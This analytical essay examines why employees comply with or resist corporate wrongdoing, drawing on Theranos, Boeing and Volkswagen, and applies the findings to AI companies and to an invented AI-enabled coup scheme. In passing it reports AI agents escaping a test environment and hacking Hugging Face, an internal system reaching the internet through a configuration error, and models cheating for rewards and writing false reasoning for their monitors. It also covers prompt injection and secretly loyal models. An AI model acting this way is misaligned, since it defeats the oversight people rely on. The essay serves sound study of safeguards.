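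Bocchiaro and colleagues found no significant personality differences between people who obeyed, refused or reported. However, only 35 people defied the experimenter, and the researchers thought they would need a sample of more than 250 to detect such differences. They also suggested using measures more closely related to the decision. The moral disengagement scale is one candidate, since it predicted which business students would send a fraudulent fax.

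### Refusing, quitting and reporting

Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) use the term "moral objection" for speaking up against a questionable practice, acting against it or refusing to take part. In Amsterdam, refusing and reporting turned out to be quite separate. The 21 students who refused did not report the study. Of the 14 who reported it, 9 had already written the message, which is

9 / 14 ≈ 0.64,

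or nearly two-thirds. People can therefore take part in something wrong and still expose it.

The experimenter noticed that most of those who refused had made up their minds before they entered the room with the mailbox. Once inside, they avoided eye contact with him and took little interest in their surroundings. Bocchiaro and colleagues suggest that they may not have realized they could do more than refuse. By refusing, they avoided doing wrong themselves, but they did not protect the students on the list from the next persuasive message.

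Likewise, a company can give the work to someone else when an engineer refuses, and it loses a critic when an engineer resigns. Of these responses, only reporting reliably brings in someone with the power to stop the practice, but it also harms the engineer most. Bocchiaro and colleagues cite research in which at least half of whistleblowers lost their jobs.

*Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) starts from the established definition of whistleblowing, which covers former as well as current members of an organization. That definition therefore includes several of the best-known resisters, who told outsiders only after they had left.

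### Loyal to whom?

Reporting an employer's wrongdoing is fair to the people it harms but disloyal to one's colleagues. Across five studies, *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) found that people who put fairness above loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing, whether they usually thought that way or had been prompted to. In a newspaper article about the studies, Waytz and colleagues cautioned that a five-minute writing task would not turn government contractors into leakers. The Amsterdam predictions also show that willingness to report doesn't reliably predict what people do.

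The same researchers later surveyed employees. According to Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*, concern for others and loyalty were the two key factors connected to whistleblowing. People asked to predict what would matter overestimated the organization's influence. So people may misjudge why they would report wrongdoing as well as whether they would.

Loyalty can also lead employees to speak up, because an engineer can be loyal to a profession and the public as well as to a department and a company. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers also choose between loyalties, and that reminding employees of the wider groups they belong to may make reporting easier. At Thiokol, Boisjoly argued as an engineer, but Lund gave way after his superior asked him to think as a manager.

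A professional identity can also make people more obedient. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, 62 percent of military officer cadets refused orders to give a shock in at least a tenth of the trials, compared with 75 percent of civilians. The gap was narrower in a second run, at 66 percent to 71 percent. Five civilians regularly gave shocks without being ordered to, but no cadets did. The cadets seem to have followed instructions more closely whether or not they were ordered to give a shock. Belonging to a profession probably encourages resistance only where the profession's own standards conflict with the order.

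### The resisters at Theranos and Boeing

Tyler Shultz joined Theranos in 2013, soon after studying biology at Stanford. His grandfather, the former Secretary of State George Shultz, sat on Theranos's board. John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the younger Shultz used a false name to ask New York's health department about the company's proficiency testing. In April 2014 he emailed Holmes his concerns, received a scornful reply from Balwani, and resigned. Erika Cheung left the same month. In September 2015, after Theranos's lawyers had threatened her, she wrote to federal regulators, whose inspectors arrived later that year.

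Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737 and had once commanded a naval squadron. He testified to the House committee that in June 2018, four months before the first crash, he emailed the head of the 737 programme and urged him to halt production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. His warning was about the factory, not MCAS. Production continued, and Pierson retired that August. After the crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive, its board and federal agencies.

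Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who worked on flight-deck systems, filed an internal ethics complaint in 2019, after the second crash. The *Seattle Times* reported that he accused managers of rejecting a system for checking airspeed readings during the MAX's development because of its cost. No court has tested his allegation.

| Employee | Objected inside | Left | Told outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surekha Gangakhedkar, Theranos | August 2013 | September 2013 | Testified eight years later |
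| Tyler Shultz, Theranos | April 2014 | April 2014 | Before and after leaving |
| Erika Cheung, Theranos | Before leaving | April 2014 | September 2015 |
| Adam Rosendorff, Theranos | Before the 2013 launch | November 2014 | Spoke to Carreyrou in 2015 |
| Ed Pierson, Boeing | June 2018 | August 2018 | After the first crash |
| Curtis Ewbank, Boeing | 2019 complaint | 2015, but returned in 2018 | Wrote to the Senate in 2020 |

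Leaving the company seems to have made it easier for Cheung, Rosendorff and Pierson to speak, since they no longer had jobs there to lose. But Gangakhedkar also left, and she kept what she knew private until prosecutors gave her immunity.

### Two Volkswagen employees and one plan

Volkswagen provides the closest comparison between someone who resisted and someone who complied. Oliver Schmidt met a Californian official and hid the company's cheating. Two weeks later, in August 2015, another employee defied orders and disclosed it to Californian officials.

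According to an FBI agent's affidavit in Equipo Nizkor's *Text of the criminal complaint charging Volkswagen engineer Oliver Schmidt with conspiracy* (2016), the employee who disclosed the defeat device worked in engine development. He had fully briefed Schmidt on the device that July, so the two men knew much the same. Schmidt then helped to plan what Volkswagen would say at the next meeting. On 17 August Schmidt wrote that, according to a manager, the employee should stay away so that he would not have to lie consciously. The employee attended the meeting two days later and told the truth about the device.

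So at least one manager expected him to find lying difficult. The employee may also have wanted to protect himself. Before a July briefing, Schmidt and colleagues prepared a slide that listed "Indictment?" among the possible consequences if the regulators remained unsatisfied. The employee later obtained a promise that the government would not prosecute him in the United States. He could not have counted on that promise in August 2015, but an amoral calculator might also have seen the advantage of talking first.

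Schmidt could have made the same calculation, but he followed the plan. Before his sentencing, he wrote to the judge that he had learned of the cheating only that summer and should have ignored his instructions (Malay Mail, 2017). He had an obvious reason to say so. But in April 2014, after learning that road tests had shown high emissions, he had written to a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." The U.S. Department of Justice also alleged in a 2018 indictment that when a colleague mentioned the problem by email that May, Schmidt asked whether the colleague was crazy and told them to recall the message. Whatever he knew about the software by then, he was still aware of the ethical question.

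It is uncertain who spoke up. The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen's Diesel Whistleblower Identified in New Book* (2017) names Stuart Johnson, who ran Volkswagen's American emissions office, and treats him as the government's first cooperating witness. In the affidavit, however, that witness works in engine development. The blog Washington Outside (2017), quoting the journalist Jack Ewing's book, places Johnson's admission at a conference near Monterey, whereas the official meeting took place in El Monte. Perhaps two employees disclosed the cheating within days of each other. A text on Dailymotion (2017) says Johnson was with Schmidt at the earlier meeting, where neither revealed it. If that is right, Johnson kept quiet about the cheating and then disclosed it within the same month.

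### Which differences hold up

Newcomers may resist more easily because they haven't yet learned to see a practice as normal and have no past conduct to defend. Cheung stayed at Theranos for about six months and Shultz for about eight months. But some long-serving employees resisted too. Gangakhedkar had worked at Theranos for eight years and Pierson had worked at Boeing for about ten. The Volkswagen supervisor who told engineers to destroy their document was also a newcomer, but he had run the department since he arrived, so he had more to defend than a junior technician would.

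Seeing the evidence directly also helped. Cheung watched the quality checks fail, and Rosendorff dealt with the complaints about results. A digest in The Psychologist of research by Miceli and colleagues (2012) recommends teaching employees what counts as sufficient evidence to speak out. Direct evidence is probably close to necessary, but it is clearly not enough, since other Theranos associates ran the same checks and stayed, and Volkswagen's developers had the clearest view of all.

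The digest also recommends keeping co-workers from dismissing people's concerns. Even one ally can make a large difference. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants often agreed with a group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line, but did so only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. Rebelling peers had a similarly strong effect in Milgram's experiments, but a single one made no difference in Burger's replication. Shultz and Cheung were friends who shared their doubts and left in the same month.

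However, Volkswagen's objectors in 2006 also had allies, including their own supervisors, and still lost the argument. Nobody is known to have gone to a regulator afterwards. Allies seem to help people object within a group, but going outside the company is a further step, which Pierson took largely by himself.

Money made it easier for some employees to resist. Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers when Theranos threatened him, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, and Pierson had already retired when he wrote to the agencies. But Cheung was a recent graduate without a wealthy family, and Volkswagen's heads of engine development could presumably have afforded to resign more easily than the engineers who objected to them.

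Some employees who resisted had professional duties and could be penalized for breaching them. Rosendorff, a doctor, was legally responsible for the tests as laboratory director, which gave him a personal reason not to vouch for those he distrusted. Yet he stayed for more than a year after the launch, and his successor, Sunil Dhawan, had the same responsibility and was hardly ever there. Boeing's authorized representatives had a duty to the FAA, but investigators found no sign that any of them passed on the catastrophic simulator result. Cheung and Shultz reported problems even though they had no such duty.

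A direct demand to deceive someone may matter more than any of these. One participant in the Amsterdam study saw no harm in writing the message but said that "leaving out the negative info was unacceptable to me". A student who reported the study also cited the ban on mentioning the harm as an influence. Rosendorff said managers had pressured him to vouch for results, and the Volkswagen employee spoke up when he would otherwise have had to lie in person. People can accept a vague part in a deception for years and then refuse to tell the lie themselves, though many, like Schmidt, do not refuse even then.

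### Resisters who never became known

These comparisons rely on a small and unrepresentative group. Most of the named resisters are known because their companies went to court or before Congress. An engineer who persuaded a manager to fix a fault in time usually leaves no public record, and neither does one who resigned without explaining why. Employees whose warnings turned out to be wrong are also missing. Wellman and colleagues cite an estimate that employee complaints uncovered about a fifth of internal fraud cases in 2014, so successful objections are probably much more common than the famous cases suggest.

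The people who complied are even harder to study than those who resisted, who have often told their stories to journalists and juries. Volkswagen's admissions don't name its objectors or most of its developers, so outsiders can't compare their savings, friendships or years of service.

The Amsterdam results cannot fill this gap, because the rate of reporting in a laboratory does not carry over to a company. Suppose 40 employees know about a fraud and each has the students' 9.4 percent chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all of them stay silent is

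(1 − 0.094)^40 ≈ 0.02,

or about one in fifty. Volkswagen's cheating lasted nearly nine years before anyone told a regulator. Its employees must have been much less willing to report than the students, or have taken their cue from one another's silence.

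## How staff at AI companies have responded so far

Volkswagen's staff hid their cheating from regulators for nearly nine years, whereas some staff at the leading AI companies spent much of 2026 criticizing their employers in public. The evidence about these disputes consists mostly of press reports, personal statements and company replies, and courts have tested almost none of it. It shows how some employees reacted when leaders lowered a safety standard or set aside a warning, but it does not show that any AI company's leaders planned to seize power or asked their staff to help them do so.

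### Pledges to pause

From 2023, AI companies published safety frameworks that named dangerous capabilities and promised safeguards for any model that had them. Anthropic made the strictest promise, to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them would have meant slowing down while competitors kept building. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments as a result.

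Thiokol's engineers had a similar incentive to find the O-ring erosion acceptable, but unlike Anthropic, they never decided to lower their standard. Anthropic published its new policy, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended the change by saying that the company could not bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". That looks more like a deliberate response to competition than drift.

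xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, comes closer to Vaughan's pattern. In August 2025 it set a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 percent, on the grounds that the rule did not apply to models designed for coding. It later released another with a score of 49 percent. One result just inside a limit proves little, though the students who were a word short of their target show why such results deserve a second look.

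OpenAI also found an exception. In February 2026 it rated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and its framework seemed to require safeguards to keep such a model from acting against its developers' wishes. The company argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were only for models that could also work independently for long periods. New employees may take an exception like this for the rule once their colleagues have approved it.

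Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes a review in which outside experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. The Future of Life Institute commissioned the review. It has long campaigned about the dangers of AI, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so their grades are open to argument. But anyone can check the finding about the commitments by comparing the companies' old policies with the new ones.

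### Past success and a release date

The security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that AI vendors are normalizing deviance in the design of their products, a case Willison (2025) summarizes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Companies let language models read untrusted text and then take actions, although an attacker can hide instructions in that text (prompt injection). Usually nothing goes wrong, so vendors and their customers become less careful or stop having a person check. Rehberger thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

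Shuttle managers relied on past flights in the same way. But Rehberger infers what vendors believe from what they sell. A vendor that knew the risk and expected customers to tolerate it would ship the same product, so his evidence fits a calculated decision about as well as it fits normalization.

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to the *New York Times* report *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures. Months after the emails, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging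 Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

If the executives had come to see weak monitoring as normal, they would probably have explained why it was good enough. Instead, they reportedly cited the schedule, much as Holmes told Gangakhedkar that she had promised the customer. That suggests production pressure but leaves open whether the executives thought the tests were safe. The *Times* saw messages, but the employees spoke anonymously and after the attack, and nobody outside the company knows how many other warnings executives received that no incident followed. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company takes such concerns seriously, has internal channels for them, and had slowed some development while it strengthened security.

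### The letter for Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the business, and its job was to put the mission ahead of profit. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Altman returned in less than a week. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, reportedly played a key role in the attempt to remove him and then supported his return, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

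One explanation is engaged followership. The signatories wrote that the directors lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", and many had joined to build advanced AI under Altman. But the board also existed to protect the mission. Staff who signed for the mission's sake must have trusted Altman with it more than the directors, or thought that it depended on the company's survival.

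Employees also had a financial reason to sign. They were about to get the chance to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis threatened that sale. Peer pressure probably grew with the list, since each new name made the missing ones more conspicuous. Each name also made the company's collapse more likely if the board refused to give in. The six-hundredth person to sign therefore probably faced more pressure than the tenth, and could have signed without strong feelings about Altman.

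Since all these motives favoured signing, the letter does not show which mattered most. A case in which pursuing the mission cost employees money would be better evidence. The letter is also weak evidence of complicity, because the board explained very little to staff and so gave them no evidence of wrongdoing to weigh. But it shows that almost the whole workforce could act together within days, and that they used this power to overrule the only body that could dismiss the chief executive.

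### Warnings from inside

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter, drew 1,386 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). Signing took little courage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

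Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI and signed the letter, guessed that the signatories were 8 to 10 percent of all staff at the leading companies, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. At 9 percent, the total workforce would be

1,386 / 0.09 = 15,400.

In 2023, more than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the letter supporting Altman. That letter isn't directly comparable with the later request, because its signatories' own jobs and shares were at stake. But the request drew few signatures even though it was mild and executives supported it.

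Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

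If Coxon is right, OpenAI's staff have experienced something like ethical fading, while Anthropic's have a justification. That justification fits what Bandura called advantageous comparison, but it could also be true, because a company that stopped might lose the lead to a more careless one. Its wording can't show whether it is a good reason or an excuse. One test would be whether the staff who rely on it ever say what would change their minds. Coxon's description also doesn't fit everyone at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher there, wrote two days later that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone.

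Two senior researchers still at Anthropic backed Coxon publicly. Evan Hubinger put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said that the company had no plan yet for controlling AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both men must still be aware of the danger, yet they stayed. Some who stay presumably believe they can do more good inside, though pay and interesting work would also keep people there.

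David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, left later that month after more than three years. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he objected that the company fixes problems only after they appear and urged it to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Boeing's engineers had aviation's safety habits and still missed the danger of MCAS, so borrowing those habits may not be enough. Robinson said that he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the company moved too fast for this to be practical. Jan Leike had left in 2024 with a similar complaint, that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

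Many of these researchers have more power than an ordinary engineer because few people can do their work. Companies have offered hundreds of millions of dollars to the most sought-after. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticized. Staff also claim some credit for the company's support for an auditing bill in California. OpenAI says it changed its policies mainly because its technology is becoming more capable.

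### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three members of its safety staff, Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak. Hindustan Times republished the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of what led to the firings as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak was a contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was urging companies to keep their models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, readable by people. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that hid more of its thinking.

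OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their phones, and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who was helping METR. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three deny giving any to outsiders.

They say that nobody explained the dismissals in writing. Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although, he wrote, "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said the company told her it was because she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported her mistake within minutes.

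OpenAI's research leaders replied that the three fired safety researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. The leaders said that "these decisions were not about raising safety concerns", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A spokeswoman said that using the messaging app Signal was not the only reason for the firings.

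The company has not published evidence that would settle the matter, though it has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and employers often keep such details private. But all three had publicly criticized the direction of AI development in the weeks before, and a company that had punished them for it would issue much the same denial. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* makes this point about the remaining staff, who may have to decide whether to raise concerns without knowing which account is true.

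The dismissals could frighten people even if OpenAI was justified. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and only a confidential survey like Boeing's would show how common the fear is. In September he had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. Colleagues who remember that post may conclude from the dismissals three weeks later that criticizing the company is risky.

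### Pauses and unreleased models

Both companies have also held back products at some commercial cost. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organizations because of the hacking risk, and in August it said it had no plans to release a stronger model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

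These decisions are evidence against the idea that the companies have simply come to accept danger as normal, since NASA kept launching shuttles after each case of O-ring damage. But OpenAI's pause followed a series of embarrassing incidents and lasted less than two weeks. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell whether the new model was safer or the company had become more tolerant of risk.

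A week later, Mills (2026) reported on the alarm inside the two companies in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources. According to Infobae's summary, the sources said that stronger models were better at cheating for rewards in training and sometimes wrote false reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives had lost touch with the risks and would put profit first.

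Two dozen anonymous sources out of thousands of employees can't show what most staff think, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to strengthen security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Customers and independent researchers also cannot test an internal model, so the public would depend more on the company's own staff, and any auditors it let in, to learn what the model could do.

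## What the accounts predict if AI company leaders escalated a scheme by small steps

Most disputes at AI companies so far have been about accidents and racing, but leaders could also do harm on purpose. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try, though they don't accuse anyone of planning it.

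Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Davidson told Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a military regime in Ghana handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. Leaders who could replace people with obedient AI systems would not have to win them over. An AI company's leaders could also keep the strongest models for themselves, or build models with secret loyalties, which appear to serve their users while working for someone else.

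All this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Forethought wrote that year that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty took so much technical work that it would be very hard to do unnoticed. For a time, then, leaders with such plans would still need engineers, but fewer each year. The Amsterdam experiment gives a rough idea of why the number matters. If 40 people knew about a scheme and reported it at the students' rate, somebody would almost certainly speak up. In smaller groups, the chance that everyone stays silent is

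(1 − 0.094)^10 ≈ 0.37 for ten people and (1 − 0.094)^3 ≈ 0.74 for three.

Employees may be less willing to report than the students were, but a scheme that needs fewer people is easier to keep secret even if nobody becomes less honest.

### A scheme in five steps

The following scheme is invented, though Forethought warns of most of its steps. A company builds a model that is very good at hacking and, for security reasons, lets only a small group use it. Its leaders then ask for an exemption from the logging and review that apply to everyone else, because monitoring slows them down or creates legal risk. Next, the company retrains the model to give more weight to the leaders' instructions. When some employees discuss the change with outside experts, the company investigates them for leaking and fires a few of them. Finally, the leaders openly use the model against their opponents, for example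 by breaking into a government's computers.

Everything before the open misuse could be innocent. Forethought expects companies to restrict dangerous models, and companies do face real spies. OpenAI's leak inquiry and its firing of three safety researchers came just after the arrest of a man accused of bugging the company's meetings, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Even the retraining could look like ordinary product work. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace senior engineers, and some staff want it to follow ethical rules as well as the law. Managers persuade them that this would harm productivity, so the system will follow unethical instructions as long as they are legal, which might include instructions to give later models a secret loyalty.

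AI companies usually set their own rules about who may use a model without logging, so their leaders can rewrite them. That would give staff a less fixed standard for judging each step than Volkswagen's engineers had, since those engineers were breaking a regulator's rule. The situation would be closer to the one at NASA, where the people responsible for the boosters decided how much damage was acceptable. Normalization of deviance therefore fits the early steps of this scheme better than it fitted Volkswagen's fraud.

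Anthropic's staff have one public standard, the "constitution" that sets out how the company's Claude models should behave. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, it tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". An engineer who had to weaken that behaviour could see that this conflicted with the text. But the constitution does not say who must approve changes to it, as thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

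### What staff would do at each step

The table shows what each account implies about most of the staff involved. Every entry is inferred from other settings, since nobody has observed such a scheme at an AI company. The quoted excuses are invented.

| Account | Restricted access | Leaders' exemption | Retrained model | Leak investigations | Open misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | Accept it as ordinary security | Accept it, and later cite it as precedent | Compare the change only with the last one | Get used to dismissals | Become alarmed, but late |
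| Ethical fading | See a security matter | See a paperwork matter | See a tuning problem | See a personnel matter | See the ethical question once somebody asks it |
| Moral disengagement | Need no excuse | "They answer for it, not us" | "Someone else will check it" | "They broke the rules" | "A rival would do worse" |
| Incremental commitment | Agree to something small | Agree, having agreed before | Struggle to explain a refusal now | Keep quiet about their own part | Carry on if deeply involved |
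| Obedience | Comply | Comply | Comply, especially if a superior is present | Stop talking to outsiders | Comply unless authorities disagree |
| Engaged followership | Help gladly, for safety's sake | Agree if they trust the leaders | Find ways to improve it | Side with the company | Rebel if they feel betrayed |
| Target pressure | Accept it if the launch stays on time | Skip reviews to save time | Pass doubtful tests before a deadline | Stay silent out of fear | Hide problems if their jobs depend on it |
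| Institutionalization | Turn it into a procedure | Build it into the software | Pass the change on to the next model | Teach newcomers not to ask | Keep the system running without a new decision |

Nearly any behaviour would fit one of these rows, so the accounts are only useful if something could prove each of them wrong.

| Account | What would count against its forecast |
|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | Staff object to each new exception as strongly as to the first |
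| Ethical fading | Early messages show staff debating whether the step is right |
| Moral disengagement | Staff go along without offering reasons, even in private |
| Incremental commitment | People who face the whole request at once agree just as often |
| Obedience | Staff comply just as much when the board forbids it |
| Engaged followership | Staff who don't believe in the mission help just as eagerly |
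| Target pressure | Teams without deadlines skip as many reviews |
| Institutionalization | The exemption ends when the leaders who wanted it leave |

The amoral calculation account, which rivals most of the others, predicts that staff will go along with the scheme while their shares are rising and the risk of prosecution is low. Early resignations by people who gave up large sums would be evidence against it.

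### Small steps or a shared mission

The experiments conflict on whether small steps draw people into wrongdoing, and the evidence on whether people will do harm for a cause is also mixed.

At an AI company, appealing to the mission would probably win more cooperation than escalating by small steps, at least early on. Many staff joined because they think AI is dangerous and that their employer will handle it better than a rival. Leaders could ask them to restrict a model or protect its secrets for the sake of safety without building up to it gradually. This forecast is an inference from engaged followership and from Jacob Coxon's description of his colleagues at Anthropic. It would be wrong if the same steps won as much cooperation at a company whose staff cared little about its mission.

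Small steps could still work on people who see where things are heading. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee who objected to Google's contracts with ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, recalls wondering whether he needed the support of ten engineers or just one. The one was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, whose departure he thought would be a disaster for the company. But he saw that even Dean could not keep getting his way by threatening to quit. Someone who can make that threat only once or twice has to save it for something serious, and a slightly wider exemption never looks serious enough. Leaders could therefore get past even a principled scientist by never asking for much at a time. A senior researcher who threatened to leave over a minor exemption, and won, would be evidence against this.

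### Whether open misuse would break loyalty

The accounts disagree most about the last step. If staff are obeying authority, they will probably continue unless the board, a court or a government tells them to stop. If they are following a cause, many will probably turn against leaders who have plainly betrayed it. Those who built the retrained model might carry on in either case, because stopping would mean admitting what they had done.

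Research on military coups suggests that what people think of their leaders may matter less than what they expect of one another. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Coup leaders often gather the senior officers and announce that all of them have agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each officer takes the others' silence as support. A minority of the army can win this way, even if most soldiers prefer the old government.

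The silence of Thiokol's engineers before the *Challenger* launch may have had a similar effect. At an AI company, open misuse would probably turn many employees against their leaders, but most would keep working until they saw respected colleagues refuse. This prediction would be wrong if many employees refused without first seeing colleagues do so, or if several senior people refused publicly and nobody followed.

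OpenAI's staff acted together quickly in 2023, but they did so to bring back their chief executive, which doesn't show that staff would act against a leader they liked. Open misuse would also come after the retraining. If the model could do most of the company's work by then, a mass refusal might come too late to stop anything, and staff would have had the most power during the early steps.

### The people whose refusal would matter

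Most employees could neither see nor stop such a scheme. The people who could are those who train and alter models, review code, test for hidden behaviour, and control access to versions without safety guardrails. Forethought recommends dividing this work between teams, having several people review all code, and storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places, so that anyone can check whether the model has changed.

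Security staff may matter most, because the leaders would need their help at three of the five steps, to restrict access, switch off logging for the leaders and investigate leaks. This suggests that security staff could block a scheme, unless the leaders could get the same work done by an outside contractor or an AI system. Security staff are also the people most used to treating secrecy as a virtue.

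If the staff of an AI company signed a pledge to refuse any part in an illegitimate seizure of power, the signatures would probably outnumber the eventual refusals. The Amsterdam students predicted far more reporting than the experiment produced. Signing is easy while the company is behaving well, and people who would refuse are more likely to sign. Above all, the pledge describes open misuse, whereas the scheme would begin with somebody changing a setting in an access system.

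A pledge could still help by showing employees how many colleagues share their view. It would be more useful if it named an early, concrete act to refuse, such as giving anyone unlogged access to an unguarded model. Forethought wants companies to appoint a team that tries, in realistic conditions, to get unauthorized access and insert secret loyalties. That team could also test the pledge by counting how many employees refuse its requests. If nearly all the signers refused, this doubt about pledges would be mistaken.

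### More resistance than at Volkswagen, or less

AI staff have a clear advantage over Volkswagen's engineers because people have described this kind of wrongdoing to them in advance. Nobody had told a diesel engineer in 2006 to watch for cheating software the way Anthropic tells its own model to watch for attempts to gain power illegitimately. Ethical fading should be less likely when the ethical question has already been in the news.

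AI researchers could also leave more easily. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist recalls an AI expert telling him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number had grown by early 2025, when he wrote, but he argued that losing staff could be fatal for an AI company. Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the companies fear their staff will conclude that they are "the bad guys".

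The scheme would also threaten the people who helped with it. Volkswagen's engineers expected to keep their jobs if the cheating worked, but Forethought points out that a leader who seized power with AI could afterwards replace every human, including their closest allies. A selfish engineer who thought that far ahead would have a good reason to refuse, so even amoral calculation predicts some resistance.

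Other differences make compliance more likely. Volkswagen's developers could see from the steering-wheel check that their software was meant to cheat, whereas engineers who exempt a leader from logging cannot tell from the exemption what the leader will use it for. Secrecy is normal at AI companies, and staff hold shares that could make them rich. They can also excuse going along by their fear that a worse company would otherwise build powerful AI first.

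Employees may also have grown more afraid. Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express reported that the company says it is completing contracts with outside safety assessors. Those assessors could become a check that doesn't depend on employees' courage.

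More employees would probably object early at an AI company than did at Volkswagen, and the scheme would probably become public within months. Companies already restrict models and investigate leaks, so exempting leaders from logging would be the clearest test of this forecast. If such an exemption became public only years after it began, and many employees had known about it, the forecast would be wrong.

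### Where these forecasts could fail

Researchers developed most of these accounts by studying places where staff went along, so the accounts explain compliance much better than refusal. They may make a scheme look easier to carry out than it would be.

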